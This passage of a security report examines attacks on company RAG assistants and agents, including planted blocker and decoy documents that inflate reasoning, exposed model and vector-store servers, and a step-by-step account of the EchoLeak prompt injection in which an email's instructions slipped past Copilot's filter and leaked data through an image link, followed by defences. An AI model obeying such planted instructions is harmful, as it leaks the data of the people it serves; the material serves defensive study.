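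*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) also found large differences between models. Its attack plants a single document that names the correct answer, denies it and argues for a wrong one. This was the most effective attack on Mistral 7B, but other attacks did better on some models. A company therefore can't safely assume that a jamming rate measured on one model applies to another.

Deleting the blocker document ends the attack on any model, but someone has to find it first. Xu and colleagues found that only 4 of 56 papers on RAG defences focus on protecting or cleaning the knowledge base. A company can make the search easier by recording which chunks went into each answer and reading any that appear in many refusals but few successful answers.

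### Making a model think too long

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps but often hide them from users. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that a planted document can greatly increase the number of these tokens while the final answer stays normal.

A stored document can slow down answers with a decoy, a harmless puzzle that the model has a plausible reason to solve before answering. The best decoys have many small steps that the model can check and redo. Sudoku puzzles averaged about 21,000 reasoning tokens across three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad averaged about 8,900. Most tests used Markov decision processes, planning exercises in which the solver calculates the value of each possible action over many steps.

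The researchers placed the same general decoy in the retrieved text for two sets of questions. FreshQA contains questions about current facts, which were paired with long web articles, and SQuAD contains questions about short Wikipedia passages.

| Model | FreshQA, reasoning tokens | Increase | SQuAD, reasoning tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 to 7,150 | 13× | 160 to 7,440 | 46× |
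| Gemini 2.5 | 450 to 5,820 | 13× | 160 to 6,120 | 39× |
| GPT-5 | 560 to 3,610 | 6× | 150 to 2,940 | 20× |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 to 1,710 | 5× | 140 to 2,870 | 20× |
| Mistral | 1,050 to 3,600 | 3× | 260 to 3,490 | 13× |

The multipliers are much larger on SQuAD partly because its questions are easy. On o1, the attack added about 7,000 tokens in both tests, but SQuAD answers needed very few tokens without the attack. The number of added tokens is therefore a better guide to cost than the multiplier.

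Accuracy changed by at most a few percentage points in these tests, so users would have little reason to complain. Attackers can do more damage by tailoring the decoy to the surrounding text. The strongest version raised GPT-5's average on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, almost 28 times the normal amount. Decoys also transferred between models better than the 2024 blockers did. One optimised for o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold.

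Newer models haven't become more resistant. In a later version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At the $50 per million output tokens they cite, the reasoning for one attacked answer costs about 20 cents.

### Coding agents

An agent that reads files can encounter the same decoys. Kumar and colleagues planted them in code, in README files and in skill files, which tell a coding agent how to do a particular task. The decoys in skill files had the largest effect.

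| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Other output tokens | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 to 795 | 2,657 to 9,929 | 3.8× |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 to 622 | 2,495 to 10,545 | 4.1× |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 to 9,175 | 182 to 389 | 10.6× |

Claude Code looks fairly resistant when measured by reasoning tokens, which the paper emphasises, with an increase of 2.8 times. But it also used tokens to write extra programs to solve the decoy. The finished software passed all its tests in every case, so a developer who checked only the result would notice nothing wrong.

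### Contradictions instead of puzzles

A puzzle would look out of place in a refund policy, so *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses passages that contain only claims about the subject of the question. One passage gives three slightly different figures, each with a plausible explanation, such as a different method of counting. It also states how many of the three are correct, but its evidence contradicts that number. The model goes back and forth between the figures as it tries to reconcile them.

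The test covered five commercial models, with one planted passage per question and 200 numerical questions from each of two datasets. The system retrieved the planted passage every time. On the HotpotQA questions, the amount of reasoning increased by a factor of 7 to 25. The table also shows the increase that remained with three defences.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Increase | Prompt asks for brevity | Prompt sets a token budget | Passage filter |
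|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 to 7,996 | 21× | 9× | 15× | 5× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 to 10,721 | 7× | 5× | 6× | 4× |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 to 55,665 | 25× | 3× | 4× | 4× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 to 9,795 | 10× | 5× | 8× | 8× |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 to 3,376 | 8× | 3× | 2× | 4× |

Accuracy rose under attack, for example from 72 to 81 percent on GPT-5.1, probably because one of the three figures in the passage is the correct answer, which the ordinary documents often lacked. An attacker who doesn't know the answer might therefore find it harder to hide the attack.

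The passage filter is modelled on TrustRAG, which almost eliminated jamming in the 2025 benchmark. It was much less effective here, perhaps because a passage with a correct figure and reasonable explanations doesn't look suspicious. Asking the model to be brief is worth doing because it is free and at least halved the increase on three of the five models, but no defence eliminated the increase.

### What the extra tokens cost

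The extra cost depends on how many questions bring up the planted document:

extra cost = questions affected × extra tokens per question × price per token

Suppose a company's assistant answers 100,000 questions a month with GPT-5, at $10 per million output tokens. If 2 percent of them retrieve the general decoy from *OverThink*, each uses about 3,050 extra tokens:

2,000 × 3,050 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $61

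The company would normally spend $560 on reasoning, so it may not notice the difference. The strongest decoy would add about $300. If an attacker could affect every answer, perhaps with a document that fits many common questions, the two decoys would add about $3,000 and $15,000 a month.

The delay may matter more than the cost. At 100 tokens per second, the general decoy adds half a minute to an answer, and the contradictory passage adds about nine minutes on Qwen-Plus. A company that runs its own model server pays no fee per token, but long answers occupy the hardware and make other employees wait.

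### Filters and token limits

Guard programs that look for prompt injection don't help much against decoys. Kumar and colleagues tried three, including Llama Guard, and none flagged the attack. They then had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text before passing the rest to the reasoning model. This stopped the decoys tailored to the text, but accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent because the filter also removed facts needed for the answer. With the general decoy, the filter left the puzzle in place and accuracy fell to zero.

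Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better. It cut the increase from the tailored decoys to 1.5 times and eliminated the increase from the general one. Accuracy was 40 percent with the tailored decoys and 50 percent with the general one. These accuracy figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small sample, so the differences between them may not be meaningful.

Many providers let developers set how much reasoning a model does. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing this setting only on the user's question, because an attacker could write a document that makes the task look difficult. A question about a refund deadline would then get a low setting, whatever the retrieved passages contain.

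A hard limit on output tokens is more reliable than asking the model to be brief, because the server enforces it. But if the model reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning, the attacker has blocked the employee's answer instead of slowing it down, and the company still pays for the tokens. The software could then retry once without the passages that came from outsiders, and flag those passages for someone to read.

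## How could these flaws be used against a company?

How an attacker can use these flaws depends mainly on which parts of the system they can reach. Someone who finds the vector store open on the internet can send it commands directly, which someone who can only write to the support desk can't do. Most attackers start from one of three positions.

| Attacker | What they can send | Flaws they can use directly |
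|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only submit text | Emails, tickets, reviews and sometimes attachments | File-name, XML and parsing flaws in loaders; planted instructions; blocker documents and decoys |
| Someone who can reach a component over the network | Requests to the vector store or model server | ChromaToast, Bleeding Llama, and requests that crash or fill a server without a login |
| Employee with an ordinary account | Questions, uploads and requests as a logged-in user | Missing permission checks in Open WebUI, harmful queries through LangChain's graph chain, requests that block vLLM |

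An outsider who submits text usually can't see how the system handles it. A customer who attaches a PDF to a ticket doesn't learn which parser opened it or what the assistant later told an employee, so they can't find a blocker document by trial and error. The accepted format also limits which attacks are possible. A review site that accepts only plain text keeps out malformed PDFs and hostile file names, but not planted instructions.

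This attacker can do much more if the assistant also answers the public. In CVE-2023-39662, LlamaIndex ran Python code that the model had written in response to a question. Wang and colleagues note that if a company builds a web application or a Slack bot on this function, an attacker can run commands on the server by asking a crafted question.

More people can reach a component over the network than its owner may expect. An attacker who has infected one employee's laptop can often connect to servers that the firewall hides from the internet. A web page can sometimes do the same, as Doussot showed for Ollama in 2024. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how one way of installing NVIDIA's agent software leaves Ollama's interface on a Windows machine open without a login. If someone on that machine opens a hostile page,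 the page could use DNS rebinding to plant lasting instructions in the model.

An employee can question the assistant, upload documents and see what changes. An employee in the office can often also reach the model server and vector store directly, unless the company has put them on a separate network. Some flaws also let a user at one customer interfere with another customer's data. In CVE-2024-5389, a user of the monitoring tool Lunary could edit or delete prompts in datasets that belonged to other organisations.

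An attacker may be using an employee's account. ANSSI's *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from France's national cybersecurity agency, reports that criminals took over and resold more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023, using malware that collects saved passwords. Accounts on a company's own assistant could be stolen the same way if logging in requires only a password.

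### Servers open to the internet

Trend Micro searched for four RAG components in November 2024 and thought its own numbers were probably too low.

| Component | Servers found | Asked for credentials | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 3,000 | 8 | over 99% |
| ChromaDB | about 240 | about 40 | about 83% |
| llama.cpp | 80 | 23 | 71% |
| Weaviate | over 110 | over 40 | about 64% |

The differences are partly due to the software's features. Ollama has no built-in login, so an administrator has to add one with other software. ChromaDB's developers removed its built-in authentication in version 1.0.0, a few months after this scan, so the share of open ChromaDB servers may well have risen since.

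Trend Micro reported that anyone could read, change or delete the data on an open ChromaDB server. It read stored documents only on a server it had installed itself, so nobody knows how many of the 200 or so open servers held company records and how many held a developer's experiments. Tonglet reports that 73 percent of exposed servers are in ChromaToast's version range but gives no total, so the number of servers can't be calculated.

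Later scans covered more products. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 percent of which had a login at the web level (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, found that exposures of AI and LLM tools rose more than 60 percent in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

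Intruder, a security testing company, instead searched the public logs of website certificates for names that begin with "ai" or "llm" and for names typical of self-hosted AI tools, and found just over 2 million hosts. This method probably finds more company systems, since someone has given each host a name and a certificate. It misses databases that are reachable only by IP address, as a forgotten test server is likely to be.

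None of these scans covers internal networks, so the figures leave out vector stores that any office computer can open without a password. An intruder who gets into the network can use these stores just as easily.

### How many Ollama servers are there?

When Cyera published Bleeding Llama, it said the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, The Hacker News reported. That is about a hundred times Trend Micro's figure from 18 months earlier. Different counting methods probably explain more of the difference than Ollama's growing popularity does.

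Wang and colleagues searched for Ollama on FOFA, a search engine that records which programs answer at which internet addresses. FOFA listed 100,706 addresses, but only 8,103 (8 percent) replied when the researchers contacted them. The others had presumably moved, closed their port or shut down since FOFA recorded them.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, followed the changes over time. In 293 days of scanning, it recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts. Of these, 36 percent appeared only once, while 13 percent (about 23,000) appeared more than 100 times and produced 76 percent of all sightings. The project recorded 7.23 million sightings in total, which puts a ceiling on how many hosts it saw on an average day:

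7,230,000 sightings / 293 days ≈ 24,700 per day

The true daily number is lower if the scanner sometimes recorded the same host twice in a day.

In the most recent count, Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on November 10, 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

| Count | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| over 3,000 | Trend Micro | Open servers found in November 2024 |
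| 100,706 | Wang and colleagues | Addresses listed by a search engine |
| 8,103 | Wang and colleagues | Listed addresses that replied |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days |
| at most 24,700 | Calculated from SentinelLABS | Hosts seen on an average day |
| over 300,000 | Cyera | Method not given |
| 7,675 | Rapid7 | Open servers on one day in November 2026 |

Counts of servers online at one time range from a few thousand to perhaps 25,000. Cyera's figure fits better with a list that keeps old addresses, and it is a poor estimate of how many servers an attacker could have stolen data from on a given day.

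Rapid7 found that 28 percent of these open servers, or roughly 2,100, also had an embedding model, and it suspects that many of those serve RAG systems with internal documents. SentinelLABS also found servers with both chat and embedding models. It warns that if such a system answers strangers, they can ask it to summarise a project plan or list the API keys mentioned in the company's code. Many of the open servers don't belong to companies, however. SentinelLABS found 56 percent of hosts on the networks of telecom providers, which include home connections.

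### Known flaws on live servers

Wang and colleagues measured how common publicly known flaws, called n-days, are on live servers. They requested each server's version number and compared it with the versions named in security advisories for 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects. Of 63,243 live services, 28,870 (45.6 percent) ran a version with at least one of these flaws. Three products account for 91.6 percent of the vulnerable services: Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, a platform for building applications on language models.

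| Product | Live services | With a known flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGFlow | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |

RAGFlow has the highest rate in the table. Two flaws that let an attacker run code on its servers affected 1,165 services between them.

A version number is only indirect evidence that a server is vulnerable. An administrator may have blocked the vulnerable function with a proxy, and some flaws are exploitable only with certain settings or an account. But the method also misses flaws that were unpublished at the time. Bleeding Llama and ChromaToast became public after Wang and colleagues collected their data, so many of the servers they counted as safe were probably vulnerable.

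The researchers paired each live service with each flaw that affected it and sorted 81,294 of these pairs by what an attacker could harm. Service availability was the largest group, with 50,370 pairs (62 percent), followed by model files with 28,862, computing power with 17,180 and sensitive datasets with 14,731. One pair can count in several groups. In the same data, uncontrolled resource consumption was the cause of only 4.4 percent of flaws, but other flaws can also lead to denial of service because an attacker who can run code or delete files can stop the service.

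### An attack on a support assistant

Norwick, a fictional maker of industrial pumps, has an assistant that helps its support staff answer customers. The assistant's knowledge base holds manuals, past tickets, the refund policy and each large customer's price list. A developer put ChromaDB's Python server on a rented cloud machine and opened its port to the internet so a colleague could test the assistant from home. To save time, the developer started every part of the system with the same settings file, which contains the keys for the ticketing system and for the shared folder of company policies.

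In the table, "observed" means that attackers have done this to servers they didn't own, "demonstrated" means that researchers have done it in a test, and "supposed" means that it follows from how the software works.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A scan finds the open port | Observed for model servers, supposed for ChromaDB | Traffic to decoy servers |
| 2. The attacker lists the collections and reads the price lists | Demonstrated | Trend Micro's own installation |
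| 3. The attacker runs code on the server through ChromaToast | Demonstrated | Tests by Tonglet and Lammerts |
| 4. The attacker copies the keys from the server's settings | Demonstrated that the server process can read them; supposed that Norwick's are there | Tonglet's test |
| 5. The keys open the ticketing system and policy folder | Supposed | Depends on what each key permits |
| 6. The attacker changes the refund policy | Demonstrated for the vector store, supposed for the policy folder | Write access on open servers |
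| 7. The attacker deletes the collections | Demonstrated | Delete access on open servers |

An attacker could read Norwick's price lists at step 2 without exploiting any flaw in the code, because the server has no login and ordinary requests are enough to read it. A competitor who learned that one customer pays €8,200 for a pump listed at €10,000 could offer that customer a price of €8,000. Trend Micro gives internal price lists and call centre documentation as examples of what companies might keep in a vector store.

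ChromaToast matters because the keys an attacker gets through it may give access to the original documents. Without it, the attacker can damage only the copies in the vector store. ANSSI warns more generally that unless a company strictly isolates its AI system, someone who compromises it could also damage the systems connected to it.

Suppose the attacker changes the refund period from 30 days to 90 in one chunk of Norwick's policy and leaves the chunk's embedding unchanged. The search compares embeddings, so it still returns the chunk for the same questions, and support staff start to promise refunds that the company doesn't owe. Norwick can correct the error by indexing the original policy again, unless the attacker also changed the file in the policy folder, in which case indexing it restores the false text.

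Deletion is easier to notice but can take a while to repair. Trend Micro hopes that a company can easily replace the data. With 500,000 documents, 8 workers and 2 seconds per document, the parsing alone takes

500,000 × 2 s / 8 = 125,000 s ≈ 35 hours

Norwick could restore a backup much faster, provided it made one and the server's keys didn't let the attacker delete that too.

Closing the port would have stopped this attacker at step 1. An employee on the office network could still start at step 2 if the server accepts connections from there. An outsider could send an Outlook message that exploits the file-name flaw in an old version of Unstructured to run code in the ingestion process. The attacker could then use that process's keys to start at step 4. This route depends more on luck, because the attacker has to guess which loader Norwick uses and whether it opens attachments.

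### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a demonstrated attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails, chats and files. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described how an outsider who could only send text could use a single email to make Copilot leak internal data, even if the employee never clicked on anything in it.

1. The attacker sends a long email that covers many ordinary office subjects. Copilot splits it into chunks, so parts of it lie close to many possible questions.
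2. The employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects. The search returns part of the email together with internal documents.
3. The email contains instructions worded as if for its human reader. This wording got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
4. Copilot follows the instructions and puts internal data into the web address of an image. The attacker chose a way of writing the link that Copilot's link filter didn't recognise.
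5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically and so sends out the data. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules trusted.

Microsoft had a check at steps 3, 4 and 5, but each one missed some cases. Permissions didn't help either, because they limited Copilot to documents the employee was allowed to read, and the attack used the employee's own access.

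Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers were affected. EchoLeak shows that an email can be enough to steal data from a large commercial RAG system, but it isn't evidence that criminals have done so.

### What attackers have done so far

ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide published on November 17, 2026, states in its presentation that attackers already use some of the published attacks on RAG components, but doesn't name those attacks there. In February, the agency had written that it knew of no incident in which someone had tampered with a generative model's training data. The two statements don't conflict, because a RAG system's knowledge base is separate from the model's training data and much easier to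 write to.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more specific. It keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and adds a flaw only when it has evidence that attackers have used it. Three of its entries concern Langflow, a visual tool for building RAG pipelines and agents:

- **CVE-2025-3248:** a function meant to check users' code could run it. CISA added the flaw on May 5, 2025, as recorded in MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code*.
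- **CVE-2026-33017:** this flaw also let attackers run code without logging in. Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)* gives April 8, 2025 as the deadline for installing the fix, presumably a misprint for 2026.
- **CVE-2026-9198:** attackers without an account could combine several functions to run code in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

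An attacker in the same position can use ChromaToast to do the same kind of damage. Langflow isn't an especially common target. Wang and colleagues found only 987 live Langflow servers, compared with 8,103 for Ollama, so a company can't assume its software is too rare to attract attackers.

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives applications one interface to many models. Starlette is a Python web toolkit. Many AI servers are built on it, including vLLM's and ChromaDB's Python server, but a flaw in the toolkit doesn't necessarily affect every program that uses it.

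*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, which Microsoft investigated. The attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway typically stores the keys for every model provider a company uses, so it is a good place to look for credentials. These attacks are the closest real parallel to steps 3 and 4 of the Norwick scenario.

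ChromaToast doesn't seem to be in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, a copy of that catalogue with some additions, listed LiteLLM's maker BerriAI among its vendors in late November 2026, but not Chroma. This is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited the flaw, because the attack is easy to miss in the logs and victims who don't notice it won't report it. The tracker also lists Artifex, which makes Ghostscript, so attackers have exploited at least one program of the kind that reads uploaded documents, though the entry may concern an older bug than the one Yibelo used.

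Honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do, give some idea of how quickly attackers find an open server. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. The first malicious request came within 5 hours. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,090 requests per decoy per day.

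About three quarters of the requests only checked what the server had, such as which models were on it. Requests for a model to write something came from only about 6 percent of the addresses. Most visitors were therefore looking for usable servers, and the number who would have gone on to harm a real one is much smaller than the headline figure. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, sells fraud detection, so it stands to gain if the problem looks large, but this breakdown makes its data less alarming.

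Rapid7 found similar signs of outsiders in the model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers it examined (54.8 percent), KIberblick reports. On 3,091 servers, the signs included model names that visitors seem to have left as markers. On 1,817, someone had made the server load a model from a bare IP address, which shows the owner of that address that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections.

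On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to targets such as password files and cloud settings, much as in the Probllama attack. These names are evidence of attempts, but Rapid7 couldn't tell whether the attackers got the files or whether the servers still ran a version with the Probllama flaw. Servers without such names may also have been targeted, because attackers can delete entries from the model list.

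Most attackers whose motive is known wanted the model itself. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes one who found an open Ollama server, confirmed that it responded and connected it to an attack tool. The attacker didn't need a software flaw because the server had no login. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, Markovic (2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

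Such a visitor can also cause a denial of service accidentally. Each request uses hardware that employees need, so the company's assistant slows down while the server appears to be working normally. These requests can also cost the company money. Rapid7 found that 79 percent of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If the owner has signed in on the server, a visitor may be able to use the owner's account.

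Attackers have also stolen prompts from companies that run models for others. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports thefts at three of them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies, removed 125 endpoints from the group it had labelled as keeping no data. In a RAG system, each prompt contains the retrieved chunks, so a company can lose internal documents this way even if its own servers are secure.

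Nearly all the confirmed attacks came over the network, partly because scans and decoys can detect only network attacks. Lenhard's decoys imitated model servers and a gateway, so nobody could plant a blocker document in them. A company whose assistant starts refusing questions about one product may never look for the document that caused it, and an employee who can read a salary list because a permission check is missing has little reason to tell anyone.

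## Which defences work, and how well?

The best defences make an attack impossible, but they exist only for flaws that a programmer can describe exactly, such as a file name that leads outside its folder. For other flaws, a company has to limit what an attacker can gain and keep the service running during an attack. Researchers have mostly tested filters for hostile text, so the best evidence about the other defences is how the known flaws worked.

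### Checks that close a class of flaw

| Defence | Flaws it stops | Cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check credentials before acting on a request | ChromaToast, anonymous commands to Ollama | Every client needs a login, including the company's own programs | Anyone with an account, as in CVE-2026-45833 |
| Accept only listed models and file types | Models with hostile code, PostScript disguised as PDF | Someone has to review each addition | A malformed file of a permitted type |
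| Send values to the database as parameters | SQL injection in LlamaIndex's vector-store adapters | Almost none in new code | Queries that the model writes itself |
| Work out a file's final path before using it | The attachment flaw in Unstructured, the archive flaw in RAGFlow | A few lines of code | Any code that opens files without the check |

Path traversal and injection together make up 40 percent of the flaws that Wang and colleagues counted. The last two checks would not have stopped all of these, because some injection flaws involve commands sent to a shell or browser, which need other fixes.

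A list of approved models should give each model's exact version as well as its name. Otherwise the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can replace the files later. The list needs little upkeep for embedding models. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a company has to re-index all its documents when it changes models and won't change them often.

Accepting only listed file types has a greater drawback because it also keeps out legitimate documents. If 2 percent of a 500,000-document collection is in other formats, the assistant will lack 10,000 documents, and employees won't know which ones. The loader should therefore record the files it rejects.

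A path check can fail on a small detail. Suppose uploads belong in `/data/uploads`. If the loader only tests whether the final path begins with those characters, it will also accept a file in `/data/uploads-old`. LangChain's crawler made the same mistake with web addresses. The loader should compare whole folder names instead:

```
path = resolve(folder, name)          # follows parent steps and links
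if folder is not a parent of path:
    reject the file
```

The first line also has to follow symbolic links, entries that point to another place on the disk, because an archive can contain them.

### Measures that limit the damage

Isolating the parser helps even against bugs that nobody has found yet. The company splits ingestion into three programs:

1. A connector downloads the file and saves it without opening it.
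2. A parser opens the file in a container, a closed-off environment with no network connection, no keys and no other documents. It returns plain text.
3. An indexer adds the text to the vector store.

With this design, the file-name flaw in Unstructured would still have let an attacker write files, but only in a container that the company deletes after each document. An XML external entity could read only the container's files and could not reach internal addresses.

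The cost is mainly time. If each container takes half a second to start, a collection of 500,000 documents and 8 workers needs an extra

500,000 × 0.5 s / 8 = 31,250 s ≈ 8.7 hours

The delay is half a second for a single new ticket. The operating system should enforce the isolation, since a parser's own sandbox may have bugs too. In Yibelo's test, a document escaped Ghostscript's sandbox. Isolation does not protect against a well-formed PDF that states a false refund rule.

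Separate credentials limit what an attacker can do after taking over one program. In the table, each program has only the access it needs for its job.

| Program | Source documents | Vector store | Outside network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Read | None | Listed sources only |
| Parser | One file at a time | None | None |
| Indexer | None | Add and delete chunks | None |
| Search | None | Read | None |
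| Model server | None | None | None, except while an administrator adds a model |

At Norwick, the attacker who took over ChromaDB would have found no keys to the ticketing system or the policy folder. The drawback is having more keys to store and renew. The vector store also has to enforce the difference between read and write access, and a flaw can let users bypass it. For example, Qdrant's CVE-2026-25628 let a read-only user write to files on the server.

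The assistant should also check document permissions when it searches. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* in its list of risks. The entry recommends vector stores that account for permissions and keep different groups' data apart.

It matters whether the software removes forbidden chunks before or after it picks the closest ones. Suppose an employee may read 20 percent of all chunks, spread evenly, and the search returns 5. If the software removes forbidden chunks afterwards, one chunk remains on average, and the chance that none remains is

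0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The assistant would then have no retrieved text for a third of questions. Filtering before the search avoids this, though it can slow the search on some indexes.

In either case, the filter has to run before the software assembles the prompt. *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to attacks on RAG, reports a test of this with a refund policy and a hostile document. When the search returned only the best match, the hostile text stayed out of the prompt in all five runs. When it returned two, the text reached the model every time, although the model still answered correctly. Five runs are too few to show how often a model follows instructions in such text, but the first result follows from the design and holds for any model.

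Ammann and colleagues note that access limits require a login system that defines permissions for each user and document. The index also needs up-to-date copies of those permissions. If it refreshes them weekly, someone who leaves HR on Monday may still be able to read salary lists days later. Checking permissions in the source system at each search fixes this but makes searches slower. Permissions don't stop attacks that use the employee's own access, as EchoLeak did, or that read the model server's memory.

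### Limits, queues and spending caps

The container that isolates a parser can also limit its time and memory, which stops endless loops but not a flood of files just under the limits. A separate queue for outsiders' files keeps that flood from delaying the company's documents. Other customers' tickets still wait behind the hostile files, and the workers reserved for company documents are sometimes idle.

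OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends strict limits on the size of inputs to the model. That isn't enough, because a short input can lead to a long output. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented attacks that make hosted models "think" endlessly, without access to the models' internals. They note that many services charge a flat monthly fee, which leaves the provider to bear the extra cost.

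A company can work out the most that one question can cost in output if it limits both the length of each reply and the number of calls to the model:

maximum cost = calls × output tokens per call × price per token

If an agent is limited to 5 calls of 8,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, a run costs at most $0.40. Without a limit on calls, small calls can add up to exceed any budget. Microsoft's *TokenOps* describes agent runs of a few hundred calls in which no single call looks wrong. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap can't stop such a run, and built a system that tracks the cost of each run and can stop it partway.

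A monthly spending cap prevents an unlimited bill, but an attacker can use it to shut the assistant down. If the cap is $3,000 and each hostile question costs $0.40, the attacker needs 7,500 questions. Sending one every ten seconds would take about 21 hours, and the assistant would be unavailable for the rest of the month.

Dividing the same budget among 100 employees gives each of them $1 a day. That is enough for 200 ordinary questions at half a cent each, and it limits the waste from a stolen account to $1 a day. Individual allowances don't protect against a planted decoy, which makes everyone's questions more expensive, so employees use up their allowances sooner. The limit on each answer is therefore still necessary.

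### The dispute over defaults

Ollama's maintainers and Oligo disagreed about both the pull and push commands. The push command let anyone who could reach a company's server upload the company's models elsewhere. The maintainers left it to operators to filter which endpoints (the addresses for different kinds of request) users can reach. Oligo objected that many people deploy Ollama with its default settings, and that the documentation didn't tell them to filter anything.

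The maintainers' position is reasonable. According to Oligo, people mostly run Ollama on their own machines, where the same person queries and manages the models. When a company shares the server, only the company knows what each user should be allowed to do.

Oligo says other developers have found a safer default. TorchServe and Triton Inference Server, two other model servers, accept management commands on a separate port, so opening the port for prompts doesn't automatically open the one for management. Ollama uses a single port for both.

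Ollama's own flaws support Oligo's position. Bleeding Llama, Probllama and the four flaws with CVE numbers in Oligo's report all depended on management commands, so an attacker who could only send prompts couldn't have used any of them.

Putting management commands on a separate port helps only if the company running the database keeps that port closed to outsiders. Milvus has a separate port for monitoring, but in CVE-2026-26190 anyone who could reach that port could access the data without logging in. A separate port is a useful default, but management commands should still require a password.

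Nearly all the Ollama servers in Trend Micro's scan had no login, so thousands of operators hadn't followed the maintainers' advice. Operators who keep their servers behind a firewall may be more careful.

A RAG assistant normally needs only answers and embeddings from a model server. A company can put a proxy in front of the server that allows those two kinds of request and refuses the rest, including any management commands that a later version of the server adds. The company then has to maintain one more program.

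### Patches and unanswered reports

Developers of RAG software often fix a flaw much sooner than they or the researchers explain it to users.

| Flaw | From report to fix | From fix to public details |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, attachment names | 9 days | 88 days |
| Ollama, two denial-of-service flaws (2024) | 22 days | 143 days |
| Ollama, Bleeding Llama (2026) | About 3 weeks | More than 9 weeks |
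| ChromaDB, ChromaToast | No fix | Public without a fix |

In the first three cases, a company that updated only after reading a security notice stayed vulnerable for months after a fix was available. A company that updated every month would have installed the 2024 Ollama fixes at least 113 days before Oligo published the details.

Oligo found about 10,000 Ollama servers on the internet and reported that one in four was vulnerable to the flaws. That share must exclude CVE-2024-39719, which apparently still had no fix when Oligo published.

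Frequent updates can also introduce problems. One vLLM update introduced the flaw with oversized audio files, and a ChromaDB update changed the meaning of "not equal". Before each update, a company can run a fixed set of test questions, including some that the system must not answer for an ordinary employee. Such a test could catch the ChromaDB change. llama.cpp has several releases a day, so testing one version a week or month is more realistic than following every release.

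It is hard to predict whether maintainers will answer a vulnerability report. Ollama's maintainers confirmed four of Oligo's six findings within three days in May 2024, and Oligo called them highly cooperative. In 2026, CERT/CC couldn't reach them about a flaw in Ollama. HiddenLayer got no reply from ChromaDB's developers.

If no fix arrives, a company can block the dangerous request at a proxy, turn off the feature or replace the component. Replacement is easier if the company keeps the original documents outside the vector store.

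### What the guides recommend

Several organisations and research groups have published security advice for RAG or for language-model applications in general. They all recommend controlling access to data, and their advice differs most on denial of service.

| Guide | Advice or scope on access | Denial of service | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
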